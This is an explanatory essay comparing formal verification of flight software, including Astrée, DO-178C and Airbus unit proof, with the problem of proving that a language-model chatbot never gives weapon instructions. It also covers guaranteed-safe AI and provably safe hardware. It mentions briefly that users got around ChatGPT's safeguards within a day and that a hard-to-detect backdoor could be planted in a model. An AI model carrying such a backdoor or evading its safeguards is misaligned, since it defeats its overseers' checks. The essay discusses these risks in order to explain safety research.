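# Formal verification from avionics and its application to generative AI

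## What a proof about software is and how a language model produces text

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set. Airbus relies on it for flight software. In November 2003, Astrée, a program that researchers in Paris had started writing two years earlier, proved that the primary flight control software of the Airbus A340 contains no run-time errors. A run-time error is an operation that has no defined result or that the machine cannot carry out properly, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of a table. The flight control software had 132,000 lines of C code. According to the École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, the proof took an hour and twenty minutes on a PC and needed no human help.

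The language models behind chatbots are software too, and their developers want to know that a chatbot will never give a user the recipe for a nerve agent. People often ask these developers why they cannot prove that a chatbot never gives dangerous instructions, when engineers can prove that an autopilot's code never divides by zero. A common short answer is that language models are "probabilistic", but that word can refer to at least three different things, and telling them apart requires some background.

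### Testing and proving

Most developers only test their software, running it on some inputs and checking the results. Dijkstra's *Notes on Structured Programming* shows the limits of this with a very simple device, a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and each took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A tester can therefore try only a negligible share of them and may miss whole classes of awkward cases. Users still want every result to be right, because nobody knows in advance which ones they will need. Dijkstra concluded that testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

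That is slightly overstated. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that a tester who tries every input in a finite set has proved the program correct on that set. The multiplier's inputs are also finite, but there are far too many to try them all.

Dijkstra's way out was to stop treating the mechanism as a black box. Someone who can only feed in inputs and read off outputs has to make do with samples. Someone who can look inside can reason about how the parts work together, and a single argument may then cover billions of cases. A tiny program from the Astrée page shows how. In essence it repeats two lines for ever:

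```
B = (X == 0);
if (!B) { Y = 1 / X; }
```

X can be any whole number, zero or larger. The first line sets B to true if X is zero and to false otherwise. The second line divides 1 by X only if B is false (the exclamation mark means "not").

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. The specification for this program is that no run ever divides by zero. The proof has two cases. If X is zero, B is true and the program skips the division. If X is not zero, B is false and the program divides by a nonzero number. On a machine with 32-bit whole numbers, X can take about 4.3 billion values, and the two cases cover all of them.

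Without the exclamation mark, the program divides only when X is zero, which is when it must not. A tester who tried every value from 1 to a million would see nothing wrong. A sensible tester would also try zero, but in 132,000 lines of code the dangerous values are much less obvious.

Nobody can do this kind of case analysis by hand on a program of that size, so engineers use another program, called a verifier. The worst mistake a verifier can make is to report that a property is proved when it is false. A verifier that never does this is *sound*. Authorities use guidance called DO-178C to decide whether to accept airborne software. Under its formal-methods supplement, as quoted in AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, an analysis can be called formal only if it is sound. A less serious failure is to leave a property undecided. A verifier is *complete* if, given enough time, it always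 determines whether the property holds.

The two-line program shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. A crude verifier might keep a separate record for each variable. At the division, it would have recorded that X is between 0 and 4.3 billion and that B is false, but not how the two are related. It would therefore warn of a division by zero that can never happen. This verifier is incomplete because it fails to prove that the division is safe, even though it has proved nothing false. Astrée gives no warning on the same program because it also tracks the relation between B and X.

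Bertrand Meyer explains in Communications of the ACM that Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, limits what verification can do: for any sufficiently interesting problem, no general method can be both sound and complete for every program. This cannot be the whole reason nobody can verify a chatbot, since the theorem applies equally to C programs, and the proof for the A340 still succeeded. The theorem rules out a method that gives the right answer for every program, but it leaves room for correct answers about particular programs and even very large classes of them, as Meyer notes of the related problem of whether programs ever stop.

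Designers of verifiers for critical software keep soundness and accept some false alarms, since a missed error does more harm. But users will tolerate only so many. The École Normale Supérieure puts the usual false-alarm rate for general-purpose analysers at 10 to 20 per cent of a program's basic operations. Even a rate of 1 per cent would mean a thousand alarms to investigate in a program with 100,000 operations. Souyris and Delmas of Airbus say in *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software* that the number must be reduced to zero. It reached zero on the A340, with a tool whose designers had built in knowledge of the control theory behind that kind of software.

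### From a prompt to a text

Dijkstra's advice was to look inside the mechanism. Inside a language model there is very little that resembles the two-line program.

The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. In English, most tokens roughly match words. Words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve words of a German title by Einstein. Given the tokens so far, starting with the user's prompt, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next.

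The computation is arithmetic on the model's weights, the numbers in its neural network that determine what it does. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. No programmer chose their values, which come from training. During training, the model predicts each next token in ordinary text, and a training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

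Later rounds of training use instructions paired with good responses, and pairs of responses in which a person or another model preferred one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a user asks how to embezzle money. The preferred response is a refusal, and the rejected one gives advice on fake expense reports. Like earlier training, these rounds only change the network's weights. They do not add a line of code that makes the program refuse questions about embezzlement. Jurafsky and Martin also explain that a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so a conversation has no lasting effect on the network.

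The software turns the model's probabilities into text one token at a time. Suppose the text so far is "So long and thanks for". In the textbook's example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software then samples the next word by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.44 selects "all", one from 0.44 to 0.77 selects "the", one from 0.77 to 0.92 selects "your", and a higher one selects "that". If the draw selects "all", the software appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. The model now gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The software repeats this process until it draws a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a maximum length.

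In the formula from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, the software divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 favours the most likely tokens, one above 1 makes rare tokens more likely, and a temperature of 1 changes nothing.

The probability of a whole response follows by multiplication. For a prompt p and a response made up of the tokens t1 to tn, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use the standard product, which in plain notation reads:

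P(t1 … tn | p) = P(t1 | p) × P(t2 | p, t1) × … × P(tn | p, t1 … tn−1)

In the example, the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. As responses get longer, each one soon becomes improbable, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10^44 possible ten-token responses, far more than Dijkstra's 18 quadrillion multiplications.

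Most of those responses have almost no chance of appearing. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, ran several models on 153 prompts and found that in Google's Gemma models the three most likely tokens together held, on average, over 90 per cent of the probability at each step. If the figure were exactly 90 per cent at every step, about 65 per cent of ten-token responses would still include at least one token outside the top three, and the number of possible responses of this kind is enormous. Wadhwa and colleagues worry that a model may look safe in a few sampled responses while harmful ones are among the improbable rest, which sampling seldom finds.

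### Three meanings of "probabilistic"

People who call a language model probabilistic may mean that its behaviour comes from data. Training fits the weights to patterns in text, and nobody writes down the resulting rules. But once training ends, the same input text gives the same output probabilities, apart from small differences that rounding can cause. Gross and colleagues therefore define a language model as a mathematical function from strings of text to probability distributions over tokens. This function is as definite as the A340's code, though that doesn't mean anyone can reason about it.

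The speaker may instead mean that the output comes from a random draw. The randomness enters at the sampling step, after the network has run, and an operator can remove it by always taking the most likely token. A random draw does not by itself prevent a proof. Consider a program that tosses a coin, sets X to 1 or 2 accordingly, and divides by X. Nobody can predict its output, but we can prove that it never divides by zero by checking both outcomes. We can also prove statements about probabilities, such as that this program divides by 2 half of the time if the coin is fair.

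The word can also describe what people know about a system. A tester who tries 10,000 prompts and sees three bad responses has learned something about how often the system fails on prompts of that kind, but has no proof that it behaves well on any other prompt. The tester knows the system's correctness only as a rate. The same would have been true of someone who could only sample the products of Dijkstra's multiplier, even though that machine involved neither learning nor chance.

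A system can be probabilistic in one of these senses but not in another. If an operator switches off the random draw, the chatbot's behaviour still comes from data, and if all the evidence about its safety comes from sampled prompts, only a failure rate is known. Calling language models probabilistic therefore does not by itself explain why a proof is missing.

### What the proof about the A340 needed

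Astrée's result depended on a stated property, a program that the tool could analyse, and a faithful account of how that program runs.

Astrée was designed to prove that flight software never performs an operation whose behaviour is undefined in the international standard for C, and never overflows the numbers its machine can hold. The standard had already defined most of this property. The proof is modest, since software without run-time errors can still fly an aeroplane badly. No such standard defines "dangerous instructions", and Wadhwa and colleagues state that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. Their tool instead uses an "oracle", a fixed procedure that reads a finished response and returns a yes or a no, so any guarantee depends on how well that procedure identifies harmful responses.

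Flight-control code is unusually well suited to analysis. Astrée handles C programs that don't use recursion (procedures that call themselves) or request extra memory while running, and many embedded control programs fit that description. In the two-line example, half a sentence was enough to state what the variable B did, but a language model has billions of weights, and none of them is labeled with its purpose. Wadhwa and colleagues report that sound verification is generally considered infeasible at this scale, but they dispute this for the narrower task of bounding the probability that a model's response to a given prompt passes a given oracle.

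A proof is also about a description of the program, so it holds for the running program only if that description is accurate. The École Normale Supérieure presents a short C program for which the answer by school algebra is 2 × 10^21, but the computer prints 0 because it rounds. A verifier that used school algebra would prove false statements about the program. The compiled code in the aircraft must also behave as the C source does, and the assumptions about possible sensor readings must be true. For a chatbot, a comparable description would have to cover the weights, the chips' arithmetic, the sampling step and anything a user might type.

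## How formal methods are used on flight software

As Rushby explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only complete aircraft and engines, because experience has shown that many dangerous situations come from unexpected interactions between systems that seemed separate. Evidence about the software is one part of that assessment, and no authority clears an aeroplane to fly solely because a verifier found no run-time errors in its code. The software evidence forms a chain from what could go wrong in flight to the machine code in the flight computer, and a proof can replace some of the links.

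### From a hazard to the machine code

The manufacturer first works out what would happen if each of the aircraft's functions, such as flight control or fuel management, stopped, went wrong or acted when it should not. US regulations sort these failures into five categories, from most to least severe: catastrophic, hazardous, major, minor and no effect. A catastrophic failure prevents continued safe flight and landing. The more severe the category, the rarer the failure has to be, down to about one in a billion flight hours for a catastrophic one.

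The category determines the software's design assurance level. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and level E is for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. According to Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues in *Formalise to automate*, Airbus usually develops its fly-by-wire software, which turns the pilot's commands into movements of the control surfaces, to level A, B or C, and its maintenance software to level D or E.

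Higher levels require more evidence. DO-178B, the 1992 version of the guidance, had 66 objectives for level A, 65 for B, 57 for C and 28 for D, and someone outside the development team had to check some of them. DO-178C succeeded it at the end of 2011. Rushby sees a gap between the regulations, which limit how often a function may fail, and the objectives, which all concern whether the software is correct. Few people have tried to explain why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures.

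Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift after landing. A system requirement might be that they never open in flight. The software team derives high-level requirements from the system requirements to state what the program must do, then derives low-level requirements that are detailed enough to code from. Souyris, Wiels and colleagues describe in *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products* how low-level requirements at Airbus apply to pieces of the design that correspond one-to-one to modules and functions in C. (A function is a named piece of program that other pieces can call.) Programmers then write the source code, and a compiler translates it into object code, the instructions that the processor carries out.

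The team also has to record how requirements, code and tests connect, which engineers call traceability. An inspector must be able to find the code that implements any requirement and the tests that check it, and to trace any line of code back to a requirement. Code with no requirement behind it is suspect, since nobody has considered what it might do in flight.

Engineers check each step by reading and analysis, and they also check the object code by running it. Brahmi and colleagues put verification at about 70 per cent of the cost of developing Airbus's avionics software.

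### When is testing enough?

Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code those tests exercise. At level A, the team must reach a demanding form of structural coverage called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). For every condition in a decision, the tests must show that changing that condition alone can change the outcome.

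The spoiler code might contain this decision, in which `&&` means "and":

```
if (on_ground && armed) open_spoilers();
```

Three tests are enough:

| Test | on_ground | armed | Spoilers open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | yes |
| 2 | false | true | no |
| 3 | true | false | no |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in `on_ground` and have different outcomes, so `on_ground` affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for `armed`.

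A weaker criterion might require only that the decision come out once as yes and once as no. One test with both conditions true and another with both false would satisfy it. Those two tests would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", and the spoilers would then open in flight as soon as the pilot armed them. MC/DC requires testing the two cases in which only one condition is true, and either of them exposes the mistake. A decision with ten separate conditions has 1,024 combinations, but eleven well-chosen tests can satisfy MC/DC.

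Rushby argues that MC/DC has uses beyond thorough testing. Because a team derives the tests from the requirements but measures coverage on the code, it can reach full coverage only if the requirements describe nearly every branch. A branch that no test reaches may point to a missing requirement, or to code that should not be there. A team that wants to replace the tests with a proof has to get these benefits another way.

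### What a proof may replace

DO-178B allowed formal methods as an alternative, but much of its wording about verification used the word "test", so companies found it hard to get credit for a proof. DO-333, the formal-methods supplement to DO-178C, sets out when they can. *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, by Brown, Delseny and colleagues, gives the conditions that the DO-333 drafting group proposed. The team must use a sound method, choose a notation with an exact mathematical meaning, and justify every assumption. If engineers translate a requirement from English into logic, someone must also check that the logical version demands at least as much as the English one.

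With those conditions met, a proof can replace reviews of requirements and code, and also many of the tests that compare code with requirements. Structural coverage makes no sense for a proof, which doesn't run the code. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe four activities that take its place:

- The team proves each requirement in full and verifies the assumptions behind the proof, such as the range of values a sensor can send.
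- It shows that the requirements are complete, so that they specify an output for every input.
- It checks that no output depends on an input that it should not depend on.
- It looks for code that serves no requirement, which DO-333 says it must do by review or by some analysis other than a formal one.

The check for completeness matters because a proof covers only the properties that someone wrote down. For example, an engineer could prove that a program meets the requirement to keep the spoilers shut in flight, even if the program is useless because it never opens them at all.

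Brown and colleagues state that some testing stays mandatory even when a team uses formal methods, and that it will be the primary way to verify object code. The team must at some point run the program on the real computer to check that the two work together. Souyris and colleagues add that long test campaigns also find faults in the hardware, which matters because a new aircraft usually has new flight-control computers as well as new software. If the team proves a property of the source code, it must also show that the compiler preserved that property in the object code.

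A team generally has to qualify a verification tool before relying on it. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* investigated this process because formal methods tools had rarely been through it. At Airbus, engineers qualified their early proof tools by running them on representative cases and comparing the results with the expected ones, so trust in the proofs rested partly on tests.

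### Abstract interpretation

DO-333 recognises three families of formal methods. Astrée uses one of them, abstract interpretation, which runs a program on sets of values instead of single values.

Suppose a sensor sends a whole number r between 0 and 1023, and the program computes `5000 / (r + 1)`. The analyser represents all 1,024 possible readings by the interval [0, 1023] instead of trying them one by one. Adding 1 gives [1, 1024], which doesn't contain zero, so the division is safe for every reading.

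Now suppose the program computes `5000 / (r - r + 1)`. The divisor is always 1, so this division is safe too. But an interval analyser uses only the fact that each r lies in [0, 1023]. Subtracting one number in this range from another can give anything from 0 − 1023 to 1023 − 0, so the analyser computes [−1023, 1023] for `r - r`. Adding 1 gives [−1022, 1024], which contains zero, so the analyser raises a false alarm. The intervals don't record that both r's are the same number, just as the crude verifier of the two-line program didn't record how B and X were related.

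The method is sound because each interval contains every value that can occur. An interval may also contain values that cannot occur, which can cause false alarms but cannot hide a real error.

Flight software repeats the same cycle for hours, so the analyser also needs a way to handle loops. Suppose that y starts at 0 and that each cycle computes `y = 0.5 * y + r`, a simple filter that smooths the sensor's readings. After one cycle y is at most 1023, after two it is at most 1534.5, and the limit keeps rising. Instead of calculating the limit for every cycle, the analyser can try a larger interval, say [0, 3000], and check that y stays inside it. If y is at most 3000 before a cycle, it is at most 1500 + 1023 = 2523 afterwards. Since y starts inside the interval, it stays there for any number of cycles. Plain intervals often fail for more complicated filters, so Astrée has special analyses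 for them (IEEE Control Systems Society, 2019).

Other tools apply the same theory to different properties. Airbus uses aiT to compute an upper limit on how long a task can take, and StackAnalyzer to compute one on the stack memory it can need. Both analyze the object code, and aiT also includes a model of the processor. An overestimate of the time is aiT's equivalent of a false alarm.

### Model checking and theorem proving

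A model checker explores every state that a finite model can reach. For example, a model might have two flight computers, exactly one of which should be in command. The left one starts in command, and the two switch roles when the pilot presses a button. The model can reach only two states, left in command and right in command, and the rule holds in both. If the model also allows a computer to restart, and a restarted computer always comes back in command, then restarting the right-hand computer from the starting state puts both in command. The checker finds this state and prints the steps that led to it, so the engineer can see what to fix.

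The difficulty with model checking is the number of states, which can double with every on/off variable. Fifty such variables allow more than a quadrillion combinations. Model checking therefore works better on the logic that switches a system between modes than on long numerical calculations. *Software Model Checking Takes Off* (Miller, Whalen and Cofer, 2010) describes software that translates designs from popular commercial modelling languages into a form that model checkers and theorem provers can read, and reports its use on three industrial systems.

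Theorem proving is closer to ordinary mathematics. An engineer writes a contract for a piece of code, stating what must be true before it runs and what will be true afterwards. A tool then works backwards through the code to find out what would have to hold for the contract to be met. Take a line that limits a command to 25 degrees:

```
if (x > 25) y = 25; else y = x;
```

The contract requires y to be at most 25 after the code runs. If x is above 25, the code sets y to 25, and the requirement becomes "25 is at most 25", which is true. Otherwise it sets y to x, and the requirement becomes "x is at most 25", which is true because this branch runs only when x is not above 25. The requirement therefore holds for every x. The contract should also require y to equal x when x is at most 25, because a program that always set y to 0 would meet the first requirement.

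Real programs produce many statements of this kind, and automatic provers settle most of the easy ones. People have to help with the rest, and for each loop an engineer usually has to supply a fact that stays true on every pass. Finding a proof can be hard or even impossible, but a computer can usually check an existing proof easily.

### What companies have proved

Airbus's flight control software grew from 250,000 lines in the second version for the A340 to a million lines for the A380 (Cousot 2007). According to the IEEE Control Systems Society, Astrée analysed the A380 code, again for run-time errors, in 14 hours without a single false alarm. The code was about eight times as long as in the earlier A340 proof, and the analysis took about ten times as long. The comparison is rough, since the computers may have differed, but the analysis time seems to have grown only a little faster than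 the program.

Airbus has also proved that pieces of code compute the right results. Since 2002, its engineers have written low-level requirements as contracts and used a theorem prover to check individual C functions against them, a method Airbus calls unit proof. Moy and Ledinot report that by 2013 unit proof had replaced some of the tests for parts of the critical software on the A380, the A350 and the A400M military transport. It took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because it made maintenance easier.

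Brahmi and colleagues print a real contract of this kind for a small routine that reports whether a data transfer has finished. The routine must read the hardware's status exactly once. It must return "busy" if the status shows that the transfer is still running, "error" if the transfer has stopped with an error, and "OK" otherwise. The contract specifies a result for every combination of the two status bits, so its requirements are complete in DO-333's sense.

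Their 2018 account estimates that unit proof can cover about 90 per cent of the implementation, with the remaining functions going through ordinary tests. It also estimates that about 90 per cent of the proofs are automatic once engineers have supplied the facts about loops. These are the company's own figures, from a process it was then introducing on two medium-sized projects. The company had no firm measurements of productivity yet and had not reached its target of cutting the cost of design and unit verification by 75 per cent.

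Dassault Aviation has experimented with proving that the flight control software of its Falcon business jets stays within safe limits when it receives abnormal inputs. The software comes in units of roughly 50,000 lines, each with a few hundred such limits to prove. Abstract interpretation proved about 85 per cent of them, and theorem proving handled the rest. An expert took about a month to set up the analysis, which then saved about a month of work per software release. The proofs replaced arguments that engineers had made by hand. Dassault had not used tests for this because it judged them too costly and inconclusive.

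These proofs about C code do not rule out compiler errors. CompCert is a compiler whose developers have proved that, for any source program free of undefined operations, the object code behaves as the source code does. Astrée can check that a program meets this condition. It also confirms assumptions used in the theorem prover's proofs, such as that no calculation overflows. In 2018 Airbus was moving CompCert into operational projects for level A software. It expected to be able to use compiler optimisations and skip the usual comparison of source and object code.

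In 2012, NASA commissioned a demonstration for companies and certification authorities new to formal methods. *DO-333 Case Studies*, by Cofer and Miller of Rockwell Collins, applies theorem proving, model checking and abstract interpretation to a dual-channel flight guidance system, which computes the steering commands that keep an aircraft on its path. The study shows what evidence each method can produce for DO-178C's objectives. It was not intended as a complete certification effort, so it is weaker evidence of what an authority will accept than the Airbus programs that have flown.

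### Why the code cooperates

Flight software engineers make these proofs possible by tightly restricting how they write code. Every loop has a known maximum number of passes, so a tool can calculate the longest time a task might take. The program never requests extra memory while running, so its variables have fixed places and the analyser can track them. Each task gets a fixed amount of stack memory when the engineers build the program.

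Souyris and colleagues explain that in the most critical programs, engineers also decide in advance the order in which tasks run, so there is only one order to analyse. If two tasks of ten steps each could interrupt each other at any point, their steps could run in 184,756 different orders.

Airbus also generates much of its control code in C from diagrams. This code is largely uniform, which made it easier to tune Astrée to it. For handwritten code, Airbus uses a checker that enforces a restricted subset of C, partly because the restrictions make more of the proofs automatic.

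Another Airbus program was written without some of these habits and was harder to analyse. It has 1.6 million lines, only somewhat more than the A380's flight control code, but it runs under an operating system that switches between tasks. The French research agency ANR funded an extension of Astrée for such software. After four years, the new tool could analyse the whole program but still raised many alarms. Brahmi and colleagues later judged the approach mature enough for a large set of programs of this type.

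### Where the faults come from

Most of the evidence for an aircraft's software still comes from people reading and testing it. *Formal Verification of Critical Aerospace Software* (2012) puts the A380's avionics at more than 100 million lines of code. I would not rely on that number, since the accompanying chart measures software in megabytes, but the million lines of flight control code are clearly a small part of the total. Even for those lines, Astrée proved only that no run-time error occurs. Unit proof covers functions one at a time. When Moy and Ledinot wrote, Airbus still stated its high-level requirements in ordinary language and tested the assembled program against them.

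The safety record is nevertheless very good. Rushby found in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to a software error, at least among airlines operating to North American and western European standards. Software had also prevented many accidents. Ground-proximity warnings, for example, had largely ended crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground, which had once caused half of all aviation deaths. Little of this record is due to formal proof, because DO-333 did not yet exist. Rushby thinks that experienced companies, slow changes in design and honest accident investigations may have contributed as much as DO-178B, and concludes that nobody knows exactly how well the guidance works, or why.

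He also lists one accident with serious injuries and several incidents in which software played a part. From incident reports and anecdote, he attributes essentially all of these failures to faulty requirements and none to programming errors. The sample is small and skewed, because companies don't publish their internal data and outsiders learn only about faults that led to an incident. If he is right, the main weakness is in the requirements, which most of the proofs above take as their starting point. For example, a fuel system that correctly follows its rules for pumping between tanks can still starve an engine if those rules are wrong.

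Formal methods can help somewhat with requirements. Writing requirements in logic forces people to settle questions they would otherwise put off. Rockwell Collins has also used model checking to determine whether software requirements satisfy given safety properties, though someone still has to think of the right properties.

The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of this kind. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The sensor gave a false reading on both flights. The code did what its requirements specified, but those requirements allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor and to act again after the pilots had countered it.

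The mistake began at the start of the chain, in Boeing's hazard assessment. It rated an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two categories below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. The two crashes do not contradict Moy and Ledinot's 2013 statement that no deaths had been attributed to faulty implementation of software requirements since DO-178B appeared in 1992. A proof that the MCAS code met its requirements would have succeeded, and both aircraft would still have crashed. Boeing had to change the requirements to fix MCAS, which now compares two sensors and acts only once each time they indicate too steep an angle.

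## Stating the property to be proved

Boeing's written requirements for MCAS were wrong, but its engineers could still compare the code with them. Chatbot developers who want a proof first have to write the requirement that matters most to them, because nobody has done so.

An engineer who wants a program's denominator never to be zero can write that requirement in mathematics almost word for word: for any input, whenever the program reaches the division, d ≠ 0. The denominator d is a number in the computer's memory, and the rules of C define what it means to reach a line, so a verifier needs only the program and those rules. A chatbot's developer wants its answers never to help anyone build a weapon, but the words "help", "anyone" and "weapon" don't refer to anything inside the computer.

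### Trying to formalise the weapon requirement

The easiest attempt at a formal property is "for every prompt, the answer contains no phrase on a list of forbidden phrases." A filter can guarantee this, but it is the wrong property because a recipe for poison gas gets through in other words or another language, while the filter blocks a historian's account of a gas attack.

A better attempt has to mention what the answer does for the reader. Let W be the event that the reader builds a weapon. An answer helps if it makes W more likely, so the requirement might be that, for every prompt and every reader,

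P(W | the reader gets the answer) − P(W | the reader gets no answer) ≤ ε

where ε is some very small number. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a British research programme that she directs, gives much the same form as an example: an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with doing nothing.

Each symbol in this formula still needs a definition. W is the easiest to define. A kitchen knife can be a weapon, and chlorine is both a poison gas and an ordinary industrial chemical, but a developer could restrict W to the nerve agents on an official list. W would then be fairly precise, but it would exclude every other weapon.

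The probabilities are harder, because they depend on who is reading. A page on how nerve agents affect the body helps a doctor treat a poisoned patient and does little for most other people, but it might also give a chemist with a laboratory and bad intentions the one missing fact. The chatbot can judge who is reading only from the text of the conversation, and the chemist can claim to be a doctor. If the requirement covers every reader, it has to hold for the chemist too.

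If ε were zero, the chatbot would have to refuse most questions about chemistry, so someone has to choose a larger number. If ε were one in a million, a service that gives a billion answers a day could meet the requirement on every answer, and the limit would still allow a thousand extra weapons a day. A patient user can also split a project into a hundred questions, each below the limit.

The comparison with "no answer" also gives the wrong result if a reader asks two chatbots and both supply the same working recipe. If either chatbot had not answered, the reader would still have had the recipe from the other, so neither answer made W more likely, and both chatbots meet the requirement. Ruling this out requires a better definition of causation. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general,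 though they point to theoretical proposals for both. Theories of causation can deal with cases like the two chatbots, but somebody has to supply a model of which events influence which before they can be applied.

A chatbot that refuses every question would satisfy even a perfect version of the formula, much like the spoilers that never open. The developer therefore needs another requirement that specifies when the chatbot must help, and this requirement has to define legitimate uses.

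The oracle that Wadhwa and colleagues use avoids all these definitions, but what their tool then proves is about the oracle's verdicts.

Some properties of neural networks are easy to state. For instance, token probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and researchers have written requirements for small collision-avoidance networks in terms of distances, angles and speeds. Engineers can also sometimes replace a vague requirement with a measurable one. Nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but a car's designers can require it to keep a minimum distance from every object and then work out what the camera software has to get right. It is hard to find a similar measurable requirement for a chatbot, because the harm happens later, where its operator cannot observe it.

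### No requirement behind a weight

The traceability that inspectors expect of flight software breaks down in a trained network, even if someone has written a good top-level requirement.

A neural network works largely by multiplying its inputs by weights, adding the results and passing them on. The spoiler rule from the previous section can take this form too, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

```
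if (1 * on_ground + 1 * armed - 1 > 0) open_spoilers();
```

The sum is 1 when both inputs are true and 0 or less otherwise, so this line does the same thing as the version with `&&`. The earlier version needed three tests to reach MC/DC, the coverage standard for level A. The new version has only one condition, so two tests are enough, one with both inputs true and one with both false.

Suppose training had produced a 0 where the line has −1. The sum would then be positive whenever either input was true, and the spoilers would open in flight when the pilot armed them. Both tests would still pass. Coverage would not reveal the error, because it counts branches and the logic is now in the numbers.

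Nearly all of a large language model's logic is in its weights. The code that runs the network is short, and one prompt exercises almost every line of it. A tester could instead record whether each artificial neuron, or weighted sum in the network, has been both active and inactive during the tests. But while testers can trace an untested branch to a missing requirement or stray code, they can't do this with an inactive neuron because its purpose isn't documented.

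Traceability fails for the same reason. All of a model's weights trace back to one objective, which is to make the right tokens or the preferred responses more likely, so an inspector cannot trace which weights implement the refusal to discuss nerve agents, or which serve no purpose. A developer who retrains the model to correct one behaviour may change others, and has no list of the parts that need checking again.

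A reviewer checking C code for anything that serves no requirement would notice a branch that runs only when a sensor sends one secret value. Dalrymple and colleagues note that an attacker could plant such a backdoor in a model so that, for cryptographic reasons, it is hard to find without knowing the trigger. They see promise in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do. For now, it is not close to tracing each weight to a requirement.

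Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he distinguishes between the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality, and says there are substantial difficulties in each gap between them. A chatbot has properties people want and an implementation made of weights, but no detailed specification to connect the two.

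### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and sixteen co-authors, including the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a way to fill this gap. They call a system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

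Suppose an AI system controls the drain of a 1,000-litre water tank, and the specification is that the tank never overflows. In the world model, between 0 and 5 litres flow in each second, and the drain removes 6 litres per second when open. The AI reads the level every ten seconds, and a verifier can show that it opens the drain at every reading above 900 litres. If the level is just under 900 litres at one reading, it can be at most 950 at the next. If that reading is above 900, the AI opens the drain and the level falls. A tank that starts below 900 litres therefore never overflows, however the inflow varies within its range.

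If a storm brings in 8 litres a second, the level keeps rising even with the drain open, and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, because it assumed that such storms do not happen.

For this reason, the authors want world models to be cautious. The model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, allow for more than can really happen, as the intervals of abstract interpretation do. It should also distinguish Bayesian from Knightian uncertainty. Uncertainty about inflow is Bayesian if rainfall records justify a probability for each rate, and Knightian if the engineers know only a range and have no basis for probabilities within it.

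The guarantee can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, a sound upper bound on the probability that it does not, or an estimate of that bound that becomes exact with more computation. Ideally, society should choose the acceptable risk, ε, through collective deliberation instead of leaving the choice to the developer.

Their main argument for doing all this work is that testing cannot rule out failures an attacker might find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

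The framework shows where each definition missing from the weapon requirement belongs, but it does not supply any of them. The reader's knowledge and equipment go into the world model, and W and ε go into the specification. Hatfield-Dodds objects that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", since someone now has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. The objection is too harsh for the water tank, where engineers can measure the inflow, much as Airbus can check the range of a sensor. It is fair for a chatbot, whose operator has no comparable way to measure readers' knowledge and equipment.

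### Hardware that runs only proven programs

Max Tegmark, a physicist, and Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, had made a bolder case in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that even a superintelligent AI cannot do what is provably impossible, so people should rebuild critical machines to make dangerous actions provably impossible. Any program an AI wrote would come with a proof that it obeyed stated rules, and the hardware would run it only after checking the proof. Their examples include DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one place or stop after a set time.

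Proofs are usually easy to check, so people need to trust only the small program that checks a proof, not the AI that found it. Omohundro stresses that engineers should design systems to be verifiable, as Airbus does by banning recursion and fixing the order of tasks. This means they don't have to verify arbitrary software.

In 2024, Andrew Dickson published a detailed critique of both proposals, and Omohundro answered much of it in the discussion that followed.

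### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

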